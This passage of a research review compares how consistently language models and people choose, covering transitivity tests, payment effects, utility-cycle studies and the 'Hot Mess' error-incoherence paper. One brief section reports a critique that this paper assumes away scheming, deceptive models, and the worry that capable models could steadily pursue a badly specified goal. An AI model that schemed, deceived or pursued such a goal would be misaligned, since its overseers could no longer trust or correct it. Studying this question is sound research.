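The experiment adapts the human study in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, in which all 28 people passed both the weak and the random utility tests. The models took a harder test, so we can't conclude from their 60% and 22% that they are much less orderly than people.

Researchers can't read a person's choice probabilities directly, so they have to estimate them from a limited number of answers and allow for chance. Suppose Nora answers each of her holiday questions 20 times and picks the coast over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the coast 11 times each. Her usual choices form a circle, but she would still pass the weak test, because someone with no preference between two options picks a given one at least 11 times out of 20 in 41% of cases. A model whose probabilities were exactly 55% for each of these choices, or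 even 50.1%, would fail it.

Pooling probably helped the people too. Wasson and colleagues cite the human study as an example of research that aggregates answers across items, conditions or blocks. If each person's probabilities combined answers about different descriptions, the human result of 28 out of 28 is best compared with the four out of five models that passed after pooling. A more direct comparison would use as many answers from each model as each person gave, pool them in the same way, and apply the same statistical test.

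Wasson and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's choices have the structure that weighing moral values would produce. They regard that structure as necessary but not sufficient for moral competence. They were not trying to rank models against people.

### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a single model may behave like a crowd after all. The researchers gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items that the models compared two at a time. In three of the tasks, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In the fourth, taken from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, they chose which of two people the car should sacrifice. The researchers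 worded each comparison four ways, presented it in both orders, and sampled each version repeatedly.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with independent noise could explain the answers. They call this a random utility model, but it is Fechner's model, which is much narrower than the mixtures of rankings that Wasson and colleagues tested. It implies strong stochastic transitivity (if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as either of those happens). They measured how far the answers fell short of this condition and simulated how large a shortfall sampling noise would produce. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly every combination of language model and task, and the violations remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male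 athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

This is good evidence against Fechner's model, but people break strong stochastic transitivity too, and uneven noise around a fixed ranking is enough to explain that. The result by itself therefore does not show that an AI model has several rankings.

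Chawla and colleagues went on to fit a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, the chooser draws ranking *k* with probability π*ₖ*. It then either flips a coin, with probability α*ₖ*, or chooses according to the difference between the scores that the two items have in that ranking:

P(A over B) = Σ π*ₖ*[α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*)F(s*ₖ*(A) − s*ₖ*(B))]

F is the logistic curve from Fechner's model, and s*ₖ*(A) is A's score in ranking *k*. To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, the researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to them. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, and its advantage was largest on the moral and half-life tasks.

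The number of rankings varied widely. On the moral task, a single ranking that favored protecting children and pregnant women was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective number of 4.89. That figure is hard to trust because it is close to the maximum of five, and in simulations the method became less reliable with five rankings. The researchers also say they cannot distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise correlated across comparisons. The fitted mixture also does not account for the order of the items, so some of its "rankings" may reflect a preference for the first or second position, like the one that may have reversed Grok's moral ranking.

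A model whose choices fit several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values, since models also needed mixtures of rankings for questions with a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items. Similar confusion could also explain disagreement among a model's moral rankings.

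The human answers to the moral task also split into several rankings. One accounted for 59% of the mixture and protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them, and a third made up the remaining 15%. The effective number of rankings was 2.57. However, the Moral Machine data pool the answers of many people. Because people disagree, the data would have needed a mixture even if every participant had followed one fixed ranking without error. We therefore can't use the 2.57 figure to judge whether a model that needs two or three rankings is more divided than a typical person. That would require many repeated answers from the same individuals.

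### Is consistency a trait?

If some people were reliably more consistent than others, researchers could rank a model among them. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) tested whether consistency scores are stable enough for such a ranking, using eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total.

In their own experiments, the researchers had people repeatedly split an imaginary sum between themselves and their best friend. The exchange rate varied, so the friend might receive more or less than £1 for each £1 given up. The researchers scored the choices on the critical cost efficiency index, which Wang and colleagues used for language models, and on a second index based on the largest set of a person's choices that do not contradict one another.

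The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the standard they used, reliability below 0.5 is poor and 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate. In one test, 148 people did a 40-choice task twice in the same format, with sums and exchange rates drawn at random for each choice. The reliability of the efficiency index was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on whether the format was a diagram, a slider or a list of possible splits. It was lower, around 0.4, when the researchers compared scores across formats. Among the 97 people who returned about five months later, it was 0.51, so the longer gap made little difference.

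Nitsch and colleagues tentatively attribute these figures to a lack of variation between participants rather than to people being erratic. Most participants were highly consistent, which left few real differences between them to measure. If careless mistakes were the problem, letting people revise some of their choices should have made the scores more reliable, but it did not. The group average also predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as that person's own previous score did.

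People might differ more on harder questions. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, some people gave the same answer every time while others split their answers evenly. Nitsch and colleagues suggest making the choices harder, or adding stress or time pressure, to bring out differences between people. On budget tasks like theirs, though, a group's average is a much firmer basis for comparison than any individual's score, and one short test is not enough to show that a model is more consistent than, say, 70% of people.

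## How payment and the choice of participants move the human figures

A group's average depends on who is in the group and what they stand to gain by answering carefully. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2025), 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn each made 75 choices between gambles. The experiment used the standard payment method in experimental economics. A computer picked one of the 75 choices at random, and each person played the gamble they had chosen and kept the winnings. They also received a flat fee of £5 or €5. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, call a payment "salient" if it depends on what participants do, so only the winnings were salient.

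Any of the choices might be the one that counts, which gives people a reason, though a weak one, to take them all seriously. In one of Dohmen and Gerasimou's pairs, both gambles had the same chance of paying €20, but one was twice as likely to pay nothing. Choosing the worse gamble lowered the average payout from €12 to €11, and there was only a one in 75 chance that this pair would count, so the mistake cost about 1.3 cents on average. People often switch most on pairs where both gambles have the same average payout, so that neither choice costs anything on average.

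Without payment, answers might be noisier because people concentrate less and make more errors. People's preferences might also change. They may be bolder with imaginary money, for example, and that alone can change how consistent they look. Suppose that when real money is at stake, Nora slightly prefers a safe gamble, with a value gap of 0.5 in Fechner's model and a precision of 1. She picks it 62% of the time and switches on 47% of repeats. If imaginary money makes her prefer the risky gamble by a gap of 2, while her precision stays at 1, she picks the risky gamble 88% of the time and switches on only 21% of repeats.

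### What payment changes

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviews 74 studies that varied how much people earned for their performance. In choices between gambles, bargaining and market trading, higher pay rarely changed average behaviour much, but it often reduced the variance of people's responses. When average behaviour did change, people were usually less generous and took fewer risks when real money was involved. Introducing pay made a difference more often than raising existing pay. Camerer and Hogarth mostly reviewed studies they already knew, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay.

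A drop in variance suggests less noise but does not prove that individuals choose more consistently. If payment makes the boldest people more cautious, a group's answers will be less spread out even if each person switches choices as often as before.

Payment also improves performance only when extra effort helps. In one study in the review, people who earned ten cents for each item they remembered recalled 12.0 items from a list, compared with 9.8 for people on a flat fee. In another, people predicted which students had won honours and were given a formula that was right 70% of the time. Those paid for correct predictions tended to abandon the formula and did slightly worse than those who weren't (63% correct against 66%). When people choose between gambles, effort can prevent inconsistency caused by slips, but not inconsistency caused by the lack of a preference.

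Payment can affect preference reversals without changing their total rate. Grether and Plott found reversals in about a third of decisions, whether or not the bets were real. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, agree that incentives barely change the total rate, but they reanalyzed existing data and found that incentives made people's choices and prices match more closely overall. When people earned the most by stating their true prices, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted the data as well as any model could.

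The error model from the section on preference reversals shows how both findings can be true. With *r* and *s* again the error rates for choosing and pricing, the total reversal rate is

*r*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *r*)

In this model, the total of standard and non-standard reversals does not depend on which bet people prefer, but the split between them does. Payment could therefore change the split without changing the total. But Braga rejected a model of this general kind for Lichtenstein and Slovic's real bets, so the model may not fit every paid experiment.

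Most experiments pay too little to show what happens when a lot is at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi, who could earn a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a month's income for the typical participant. In one problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Participants had to work out the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is about 7.8%, but people usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is.

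Students spent about 40% longer on the problems when the larger bonus was available, but their error rate did not fall reliably in five of the six tasks. Even with $130 at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Scores improved slightly on the remaining task, a short test in which the obvious answer is wrong. The researchers and economics-trained students whom Enke and colleagues asked to forecast the results had expected performance to improve by 25%.

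These tasks measure accuracy rather than consistency. Someone who always answers 80% to the cancer question is wrong every time but perfectly consistent. The experiment shows that paying people does little to correct a mistaken method, but the extra thinking time might still have made their answers more consistent.

In *Risk Aversion and Information Acquisition Across Real and Hypothetical Settings*, Taylor (2012) directly compared how consistent people were in real and hypothetical choices between gambles. He also recorded which prizes and probabilities they looked at on a screen. On average, people were about as consistent in both settings, took about as long, and looked at about as much information. Camerer likewise found that students who played for real money switched about as often as those who did not.

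Whether payment changes the average amount of risk people take is less settled. Taylor cites an influential experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people took more risks with imaginary money, especially when the sums were large. Taylor found no such difference on average, but people who did better on a reasoning test took more risks than others only when the choices were imaginary. He suggests that they treated the imaginary choices as puzzles and looked for the gamble with the highest average payout. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) compared paid and unpaid versions of four standard risk tasks among private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant differences in behaviour.

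Payment sometimes changes what people choose, but there is little sign that it changes how often they contradict themselves. Only a few experiments have tested this directly, though, and they could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Students and everyone else

Who takes part seems to matter more. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) had 1,182 adults in the Netherlands split points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds, much the same task that Wang and colleagues later gave language models. The adults came from a panel that aims to represent the Dutch-speaking population.

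Choi and colleagues scored the choices on the same efficiency index that Wang and colleagues used, and the Dutch adults averaged 0.881. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954, even though making 50 choices gave them more opportunities to contradict themselves. The setting may explain part of the gap, since the Dutch participants answered online.

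The small Llama model that Wang and colleagues tested scored 0.953, which makes it look far more consistent than Dutch adults and almost exactly as consistent as people at Berkeley.

Scores also varied within the Dutch panel. Older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger people, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes. Men scored higher than women, and people with more education scored higher than those with less, but these gaps were about half the age gap. After controlling for income, education and other characteristics, Choi and colleagues found that a household had 15% to 19% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the consistency score of the person managing its finances. The scores therefore seem to reflect something beyond the experiment, even though Nitsch and colleagues found that similar scores were not very reliable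 for individuals.

But a high score does not always reflect careful choices. Twenty-nine of the Dutch participants put nearly all their points in the same account every time. Anyone who does this without exception scores a perfect 1, even though they often pick the account where each point of payout costs more. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped. Both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so someone who cares only about the money should be just as consistent in the combined data. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The same check would be useful for language models, because without it a model that always picks the first account would also score 1.

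*Testing the Waters* (Snowberg and Yariv, 2021) compared nearly all the undergraduates at one university with a representative sample of Americans and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Both non-student groups gave noisier answers than the students. Most of the human rates for gambles come from students, so those rates probably understate how inconsistent the general public would be on the same questions.

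### The same people an hour later

Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment shows how much the figures can change during a single session. The 75 choices came from 15 problems, each presented five times and offering two to four gambles. Everyone saw the problems in the same order in the first and last rounds, and nobody learned any results along the way.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Violated transitivity at least once | 25% | 12% |
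| Failed to choose a plainly better gamble at least once | 7% | 3% |
| Made 15 choices that all fit one ranking without ties | 34% | 57.5% |
| Average time per choice | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

The 25% is a share of people, each of whom had five chances per round to violate transitivity. Dohmen and Gerasimou also counted the violations for each triad, and their counts add up to 430 out of 7,700, or 5.6%. The rate was 1.2% for a triad in which one gamble was plainly worse than the other two, and 8.8% for a triad in which all three gambles were worth €12 on average. Some of these violations were not circular choices, because people could decline to choose, at a cost of 50 cents or pence if that problem was the one that counted.

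After the last round, the researchers asked people who had changed their answers between the first and last rounds which gamble they now preferred, without telling them which one they had chosen in which round. In 71% of cases, people named their later choice. This suggests many had worked out what they wanted, although they may have remembered their most recent answer.

Indifference explains some of the remaining inconsistency. Only 11% of people were consistent with a single ranking without ties across all 75 choices. The figure rose to 26% when the researchers took different answers to the same problem as a sign that the person liked both gambles equally. No one made the same circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) every time.

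People who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability were slightly more consistent (the rank correlation was 0.12). Among people who were inconsistent in the first round, those who were fully consistent by the last scored somewhat higher on the test than the rest (63% against 58%). Dohmen and Gerasimou describe this analysis as exploratory.

### Leaving out careless participants

Researchers often exclude people who seem not to be paying attention, which lowers the measured rate of inconsistency. Suppose 90% of participants change their answer on 15% of repeated questions, and the other 10% guess, changing theirs on 50%. The average is 18.5%, but removing the guessers lowers it to 15%.

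Excluding only a few people has a small effect. If the 11 people Spicer and colleagues excluded had all been guessing throughout, including them would have raised the switching rate only from 19.3% to 21.3%. McKenzie and colleagues excluded 47% of participants from their framing experiment, which could have made a much larger difference.

Exclusion rules also remove some people who are trying. To stay in Spicer's sample, participants had to choose the plainly better gamble at least 10 times out of 12. Someone flipping a coin would manage this only 2% of the time, so the rule excludes nearly all guessers. But someone who made independent errors on 15% of these questions would fail about a quarter of the time. Excluding the most error-prone people makes the estimated human error rate too low.

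Dohmen and Gerasimou partly avoided this problem by requiring participants to answer three questions about the instructions correctly before the experiment began. People who were confused at first could still take part once they got the answers right.

### Chatbots among the participants

Participants in online experiments can now ask a chatbot to answer for them. This creates the opposite problem, because a chatbot that always gives the same answer would make the human sample look more consistent than it is.

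Suppose an online sample of 100 includes 70 careful people who switch on 20% of repeated questions, 10 guessers who switch on 50%, and 20 people who copy their answers from a chatbot that never switches. The average switching rate is 19%, close to the careful people's 20%. The researcher then excludes anyone who chooses plainly worse gambles. This removes the guessers but probably not the chatbot users, since even fairly old models such as GPT-4o can choose between gambles consistently. The average falls to 15.6%, although the careful people still switch 20% of the time.

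Anyone who used this sample to judge a language model would be comparing the model partly with other models. Participants who used chatbots would also be hard to detect from their answers, because they look unusually attentive. Asking people to explain their choices might not help, because a chatbot can write explanations too.

Participants in older studies are less likely to have used chatbots to answer. Choi and colleagues published their results years before chatbots could do such tasks, and Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants sat in a supervised laboratory with their phones switched off. For new baselines, a supervised laboratory is safer than an online panel, but it usually means recruiting students, whose choices are less noisy than the public's.

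### Which people should an unpaid model be compared with?

Researchers usually ask language models hypothetical questions, without payment. Telling a model that it will win money if a gamble pays out changes the wording of the question, and could change the model's answers as any rewording could, but it does not give the model the same incentive as a student who will take the money home.

When the aim is to describe how a model differs from people, the closest comparison is therefore with unpaid people who answered the same hypothetical questions. Where no such figures exist, rates of inconsistency from paid studies are a reasonable substitute, since payment seems to affect them little. Paid studies are a less reliable guide to how much risk unpaid people take on average. A model that works out the average payout of each gamble may resemble Taylor's puzzle-solvers, who took more risks than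 others only when the money was imaginary.

A model given each question in a new conversation gets no practice during the experiment, so the comparison should also use people's first answers. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's study, 25% of people violated transitivity in the first round and 12% in the last, so the figure to use is 25%.

Anyone who claims that a model is "more consistent than people" has to specify which people, because no choice of participants is neutral. A representative sample suits a claim about the public, but a hospital deciding whether to let software rank patients for surgery needs figures from its own surgeons, making decisions they know will affect real patients.

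## What AI coherence studies measured, and against what standard

*Incoherent Values?* and the studies by Mazeika and colleagues and by Hägele and colleagues all drew conclusions about how coherent language models are, but none of them gave its tests to people. Each also defined coherence differently and used a different standard.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Standard | What people did |
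|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | How often preferences formed a circle | Smaller models | Nothing (language models simulated citizens and politicians) |
| *Incoherent Values?* | How often preference for an outcome never fell as the outcome improved | Near-perfection | Checked the wording of the outcomes |
| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error that came from variance | Right answers, and other models | Gave opinions in a survey |

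### Circles among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

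The study then drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely a model's preferences among them were to be circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Circular preferences became much rarer as models' scores on a general knowledge test rose, and the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. These results don't show whether 1% is low by human standards.

To judge that, we would need to know whether the cycles came from single answers or from all 20 answers pooled. The paper refers to its Appendix C for the method, but that appendix only covers whether the results hold when things like language and punctuation change. A chart caption mentions cycles in "sampled preferences", which could mean either.

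If the researchers used single answers, the comparable human rate of circular triads is about half the switching rate, or roughly 10% for gambles and hard kidney cases. By that standard, the largest models would look at least ten times more consistent than people. But people switched on only 1% to 2% of the easy kidney questions, which implies that 0.5% to 1% of triads are circular. Many of the 500 outcomes are probably easy to rank too, since few people would waver between a kayak and an asteroid strike, so the models may have been no more consistent than people would be.

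The comparison changes greatly if the researchers pooled the answers. Suppose a person's single answers form a circle in 10% of triads. If we took the majority of 20 answers to each question, settling ties by a coin flip, that person's choices would form a circle in only about one triad in 86,000. A model with circles in 0.5% of triads would then look about 400 times less consistent than that person, although close calls between similar outcomes might explain much of the gap.

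The choice of pairs also affects the number of circles. 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them and concentrated on pairs that seemed close in value. That should produce more circles than a random selection. However, their method includes an optional step that fills in missing pairs with predictions from the utilities fitted to the model's choices. Those predictions all follow one ranking, so they cannot form a circle among themselves. Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether the triads included any predicted pairs.

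Averaging over both orders hides another kind of inconsistency. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, taking whichever option came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and always chose the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think models answer this way to express indifference when the question does not allow it. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made fitted utilities better at predicting many models' choices. But if a person took the money in one order and the car in the other, most researchers would count that as a switch. A fair comparison would average over both orders for people as well.

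Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when the language, phrasing, or answer labels changed, and found strong correlations. But two sets of utilities that each follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.95 still order about 10% of pairs differently, and at 0.99 they order 4.5% differently. These correlations therefore can't be compared directly with the share of people who change their answer when a question is reworded.

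The models looked less coherent when they answered in their own words. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Like the tests for preference reversals, this test compares answers in two formats, so its rate is not comparable with the rate of circles.

### Ladders of better and better outcomes

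In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar argue that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They reason that a model that prefers A to B should still prefer A when A gets better. To test this, they took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. One ladder has a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment at the bottom, being happy for ten minutes in the middle, and feeling a happiness more intense than any they have felt before at the top.

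Each language model compared each of the ladder's seven steps with 30 fixed statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death. It made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order. The win rate is the share of trials in which the model chooses the ladder statement. This rate should never fall as the steps improve, and the whole curve fails if it falls even once.

Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 model configurations, some with reasoning switched on. On average, 59.5% of curves passed. Pass rates ranged from 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had not been trained to act as an assistant, to 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. They compare these results with the near-100% pass rate they would expect from a coherent model, and conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

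The near-100% standard comes from theory. Human reviewers marked 35 of the original 146 ladders for revision, but no human took the test, so we don't know what people would score.

A curve can fail at any of six points, so the pass rate makes decreases seem more common than they are. If decreases were independent and equally likely at each point, a rate of about 8% per point would produce an average pass rate of 59.5%. Each triad in Mazeika's rate of circles has only one chance to fail, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

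A decrease can also occur without circular preferences, although the *Incoherent Values?* website describes decreases as circular. Suppose a model chooses the fifth step over the alligator 90% of the time, the sixth step over the alligator 80% of the time, and usually the sixth step over the fifth. Its usual choices fit a ranking: sixth step, fifth step, alligator. They would form a circle only if the win rate against the alligator fell from above 50% to below it, for example from 60% to 40%.

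Every true decrease violates strong stochastic transitivity, provided that the model usually prefers the higher step. People often violate strong stochastic transitivity too, so they would probably also fall short of the near-100% standard.

Large decreases in win rate are good evidence against the explanation that a model was simply switching between sensible rankings. If a model drew a new ranking for every answer, but every ranking put the sixth step above the fifth, its true win rate could not fall from the fifth step to the sixth. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

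### How often would a coherent chooser fail?

Even a chooser whose true win rate never falls can fail the test by chance. Suppose the true rate is 50% at two neighbouring steps, and the chooser answers 20 times at each. The two counts will be equal with probability

P(tie) = C(40, 20)/2⁴⁰ ≈ 12.5%

The second count is otherwise equally likely to be lower or higher, so a false decrease will appear about 44% of the time. If the true rate rises from 50% to 55%, a false decrease will still appear about 32% of the time.

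The table extends this to seven steps for choosers whose true win rate is the same at every step. They all meet the paper's definition of coherence, because their true rates never fall.

| True win rate at every step | False decrease between two neighbouring steps | Curves that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 0.2% |
| 89% | 40% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 15% | 31% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The 89% row represents someone who always prefers the ladder statement but makes errors about 11% of the time, which means switching answers on 20% of repeated questions. This person would fail almost every curve. Someone who made errors only 1% of the time would still fail more than two-thirds. People would do better on ladders where their preference rose steeply from step to step, but near-perfection is not a realistic standard for anyone whose answers vary at random.

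These calculations assume that the 20 answers are independent, but the models' answers were not. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word each time. Ten repeats of the same prompt will then mostly produce the same answer, so chance probably caused far fewer decreases than the table suggests. But the 20 trials may also contain little more information than two trials, one in each order, so a single changed answer, repeated ten times, could lower the win rate from 100% to 50%.

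The paper describes simulating new answers at the observed rates to estimate how many decreases come from sampling noise, but its tables do not report the results. People have no temperature setting, so a comparison with them would need to allow for noise in their answers or estimate how often their true win rates fell.

The test penalizes small dips but not flat curves. A model that always chose the alligator over the ladder statement would score 100%. Opus 4.6 got the highest score, and its average win rates stayed notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Flat curves can be coherent, since someone could reasonably value an alligator's life above any ten minutes of happiness. But many of Opus's passes may come from comparisons where improving the ladder statement made little difference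 to its choice.

The low score for the untrained GLM-4.5 is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that its preferences ran strongly in the wrong direction, but 87.4% of its curves had a significant upward trend, which better fits small dips on rising curves. They scored this model from the probabilities it gave each answer, but counted the other models' answers. If they used those probabilities directly, even a tiny dip would have made a curve fail.

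Larger models did not always pass more often, which is evidence against a simple rule that coherence grows with size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's pass rates were 25.3% for the smallest model, 54.1% for the middle one and 41.3% for the largest. Reasoning raised them to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. It also raised Opus 4.6's pass rate slightly, but lowered that of GLM-4.5's assistant version from 79.5% to 70.7%. However, because flat curves pass, a higher pass rate does not always mean that a model followed the ladder more closely.

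The paper also reports that models were least consistent on personal freedom and religion, and suggests that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data. But only three of the 100 ladders were about personal freedom and only one about religion.

### What share of the error is inconsistent?

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence by splitting the error on each question into bias and variance, then adding up across questions:

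Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose a model writes code that passes a test in 70% of attempts. Its error is 0.3. The average result falls 0.3 short of a pass, so bias² is 0.09, and the remaining 0.21 is variance. Error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 70%, which equals the pass rate.

This is true of any single pass-or-fail test, which makes the measure behave very differently from a switching rate.

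| Chance of passing | Switching rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 89% | 20% | 89% |
| 99% | 2% | 99% |

A model that passes 99% of the time almost never switches, but nearly all of its error counts as incoherent because its rare failures are exceptions to its usual behavior. A high incoherence score therefore does not mean that a chooser is erratic in the ordinary sense.

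Hägele and colleagues measured this on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, collecting at least 30 answers to each from every model. For the multiple-choice questions they mainly used a related formula based on the logarithms of the probabilities, but squared error gave a similar pattern. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models (o3-mini and o4-mini), and the Qwen3 family.

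Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. The software repairs showed the same pattern when models took more actions. This is stronger evidence that long reasoning and inconsistent errors go together, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

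By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence further, because variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stays the same.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the rise noisy. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models tested on general knowledge. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster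 than their variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of the remaining error.

The paper includes no human equivalent of these measurements. For the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each. Some of the variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt rather than from repetition alone, so a human comparison would need to vary the examples people saw as well as repeat the questions.

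### A high share of a small error

A 2026 reply, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects to drawing conclusions about safety from a ratio. In its example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of the model's error comes from variance, but the total error is so small that the ratio offers no assurance that the model won't pursue a harmful goal. The reply adds that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as extremely coherent.

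Hägele and colleagues made the measure relative so that they could compare models with different error rates, and they also report the errors themselves. The ratio shows which kind of failure is more common, but not whether consistent failures are rare or harmless, since one consistent failure could matter more than many random ones.

The reply also objects that the paper largely assumes away models that scheme and deceive. The researchers do acknowledge a related limit. They believe their tasks had well-specified goals, and they worry that bias could come to dominate the errors of very capable models trained towards a badly specified goal. Their finding that errors become more variable with longer reasoning therefore doesn't rule out a future model that steadily pursues the wrong goal.

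### Asking people who seems incoherent

The only human data in the three studies come from a survey that Hägele and colleagues reprint. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote their paper, ran the survey to explore his "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

Four of the fifteen participants listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and human institutions, 60 entries in total. Another five ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This was true among living things (including people), among AI models, and among organisations.

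Sohl-Dickstein sensibly withheld his hypothesis from participants, shuffled the starting order, and asked each person about only one quality. But the survey recorded six people's impressions of coherence. Nobody observed the well-known people on the list making repeated choices, so the survey can't show how often they contradicted themselves. A rank also doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of inconsistency. If all six raters had ranked a politician below a chatbot for coherence, the politician might have changed answers on 20% of repeated questions or on 2%.

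Reputation could also explain the results. People may know more about a famous person's mistakes and conflicting projects than about an insect's, and may find it easier to imagine that a simple organism has one goal. The sample wasn't random either. Jakub says in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends, though they may also have been experts, as Anthropic describes the participants.

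Raters were asked, in a single question, how well one fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that this mixes at least two notions of coherence. Another commenter thinks the raters were probably judging something real, and agrees that Google is less coherent, though more capable, than when it had fewer than ten employees. But a company can pursue many conflicting projects while each of its employees answers repeated questions consistently, so even a correct judgment of its coherence would not provide a human baseline for choice inconsistency.

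## People and AI systems given the same test

A few researchers have given people and language models the same questions and reached different conclusions. In one study that included GPT-4o, large models were at least as consistent as the human participants. In another, which also included GPT-4o, rewording a question changed the models' answers far more than it changed people's.

### Questions about values

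In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested how consistent answers are on subjects such as euthanasia and women's rights. They had GPT-4 write several yes-or-no questions on each subject and reword each one in several ways. 81 people answered every version of the same questions, and another 84 each answered a set of related questions about one subject.

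Scores ran from 0 (all answers agreed) to about 0.46 (complete contradiction). On related questions, people averaged 0.29 and the chat version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19. The base version of Llama 3, which was not trained as an assistant, averaged 0.12. On both tests, the larger models were at least as consistent as people.

Related questions are a poor test of choice inconsistency, though. One question was whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, and another was whether people could misuse it if it became legal. Someone can sensibly say yes to both, but the scoring would treat one answer as support and the other as opposition. Some of the 0.29 may therefore reflect nuanced views.

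The reworded questions are a better test, and people and models saw the same text. But people saw all the versions in one survey that typically took two and a half minutes, while the models received each version separately. Moore and colleagues also recorded the probability each model gave to each answer, whereas people only answered yes or no. They acknowledge that this difference probably made people look too inconsistent. The gap between people and models narrowed when they used a measure that counted only each model's most likely answer.

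Newer models can also be more consistent than people. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with twenty sources of human data in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* and found that the models often answer too consistently. They count this as a fault because the models were standing in for survey respondents, who sometimes change their answers. They measured how well models imitate people, which may differ from how consistent models are when answering as themselves.

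### Tversky's gambles again

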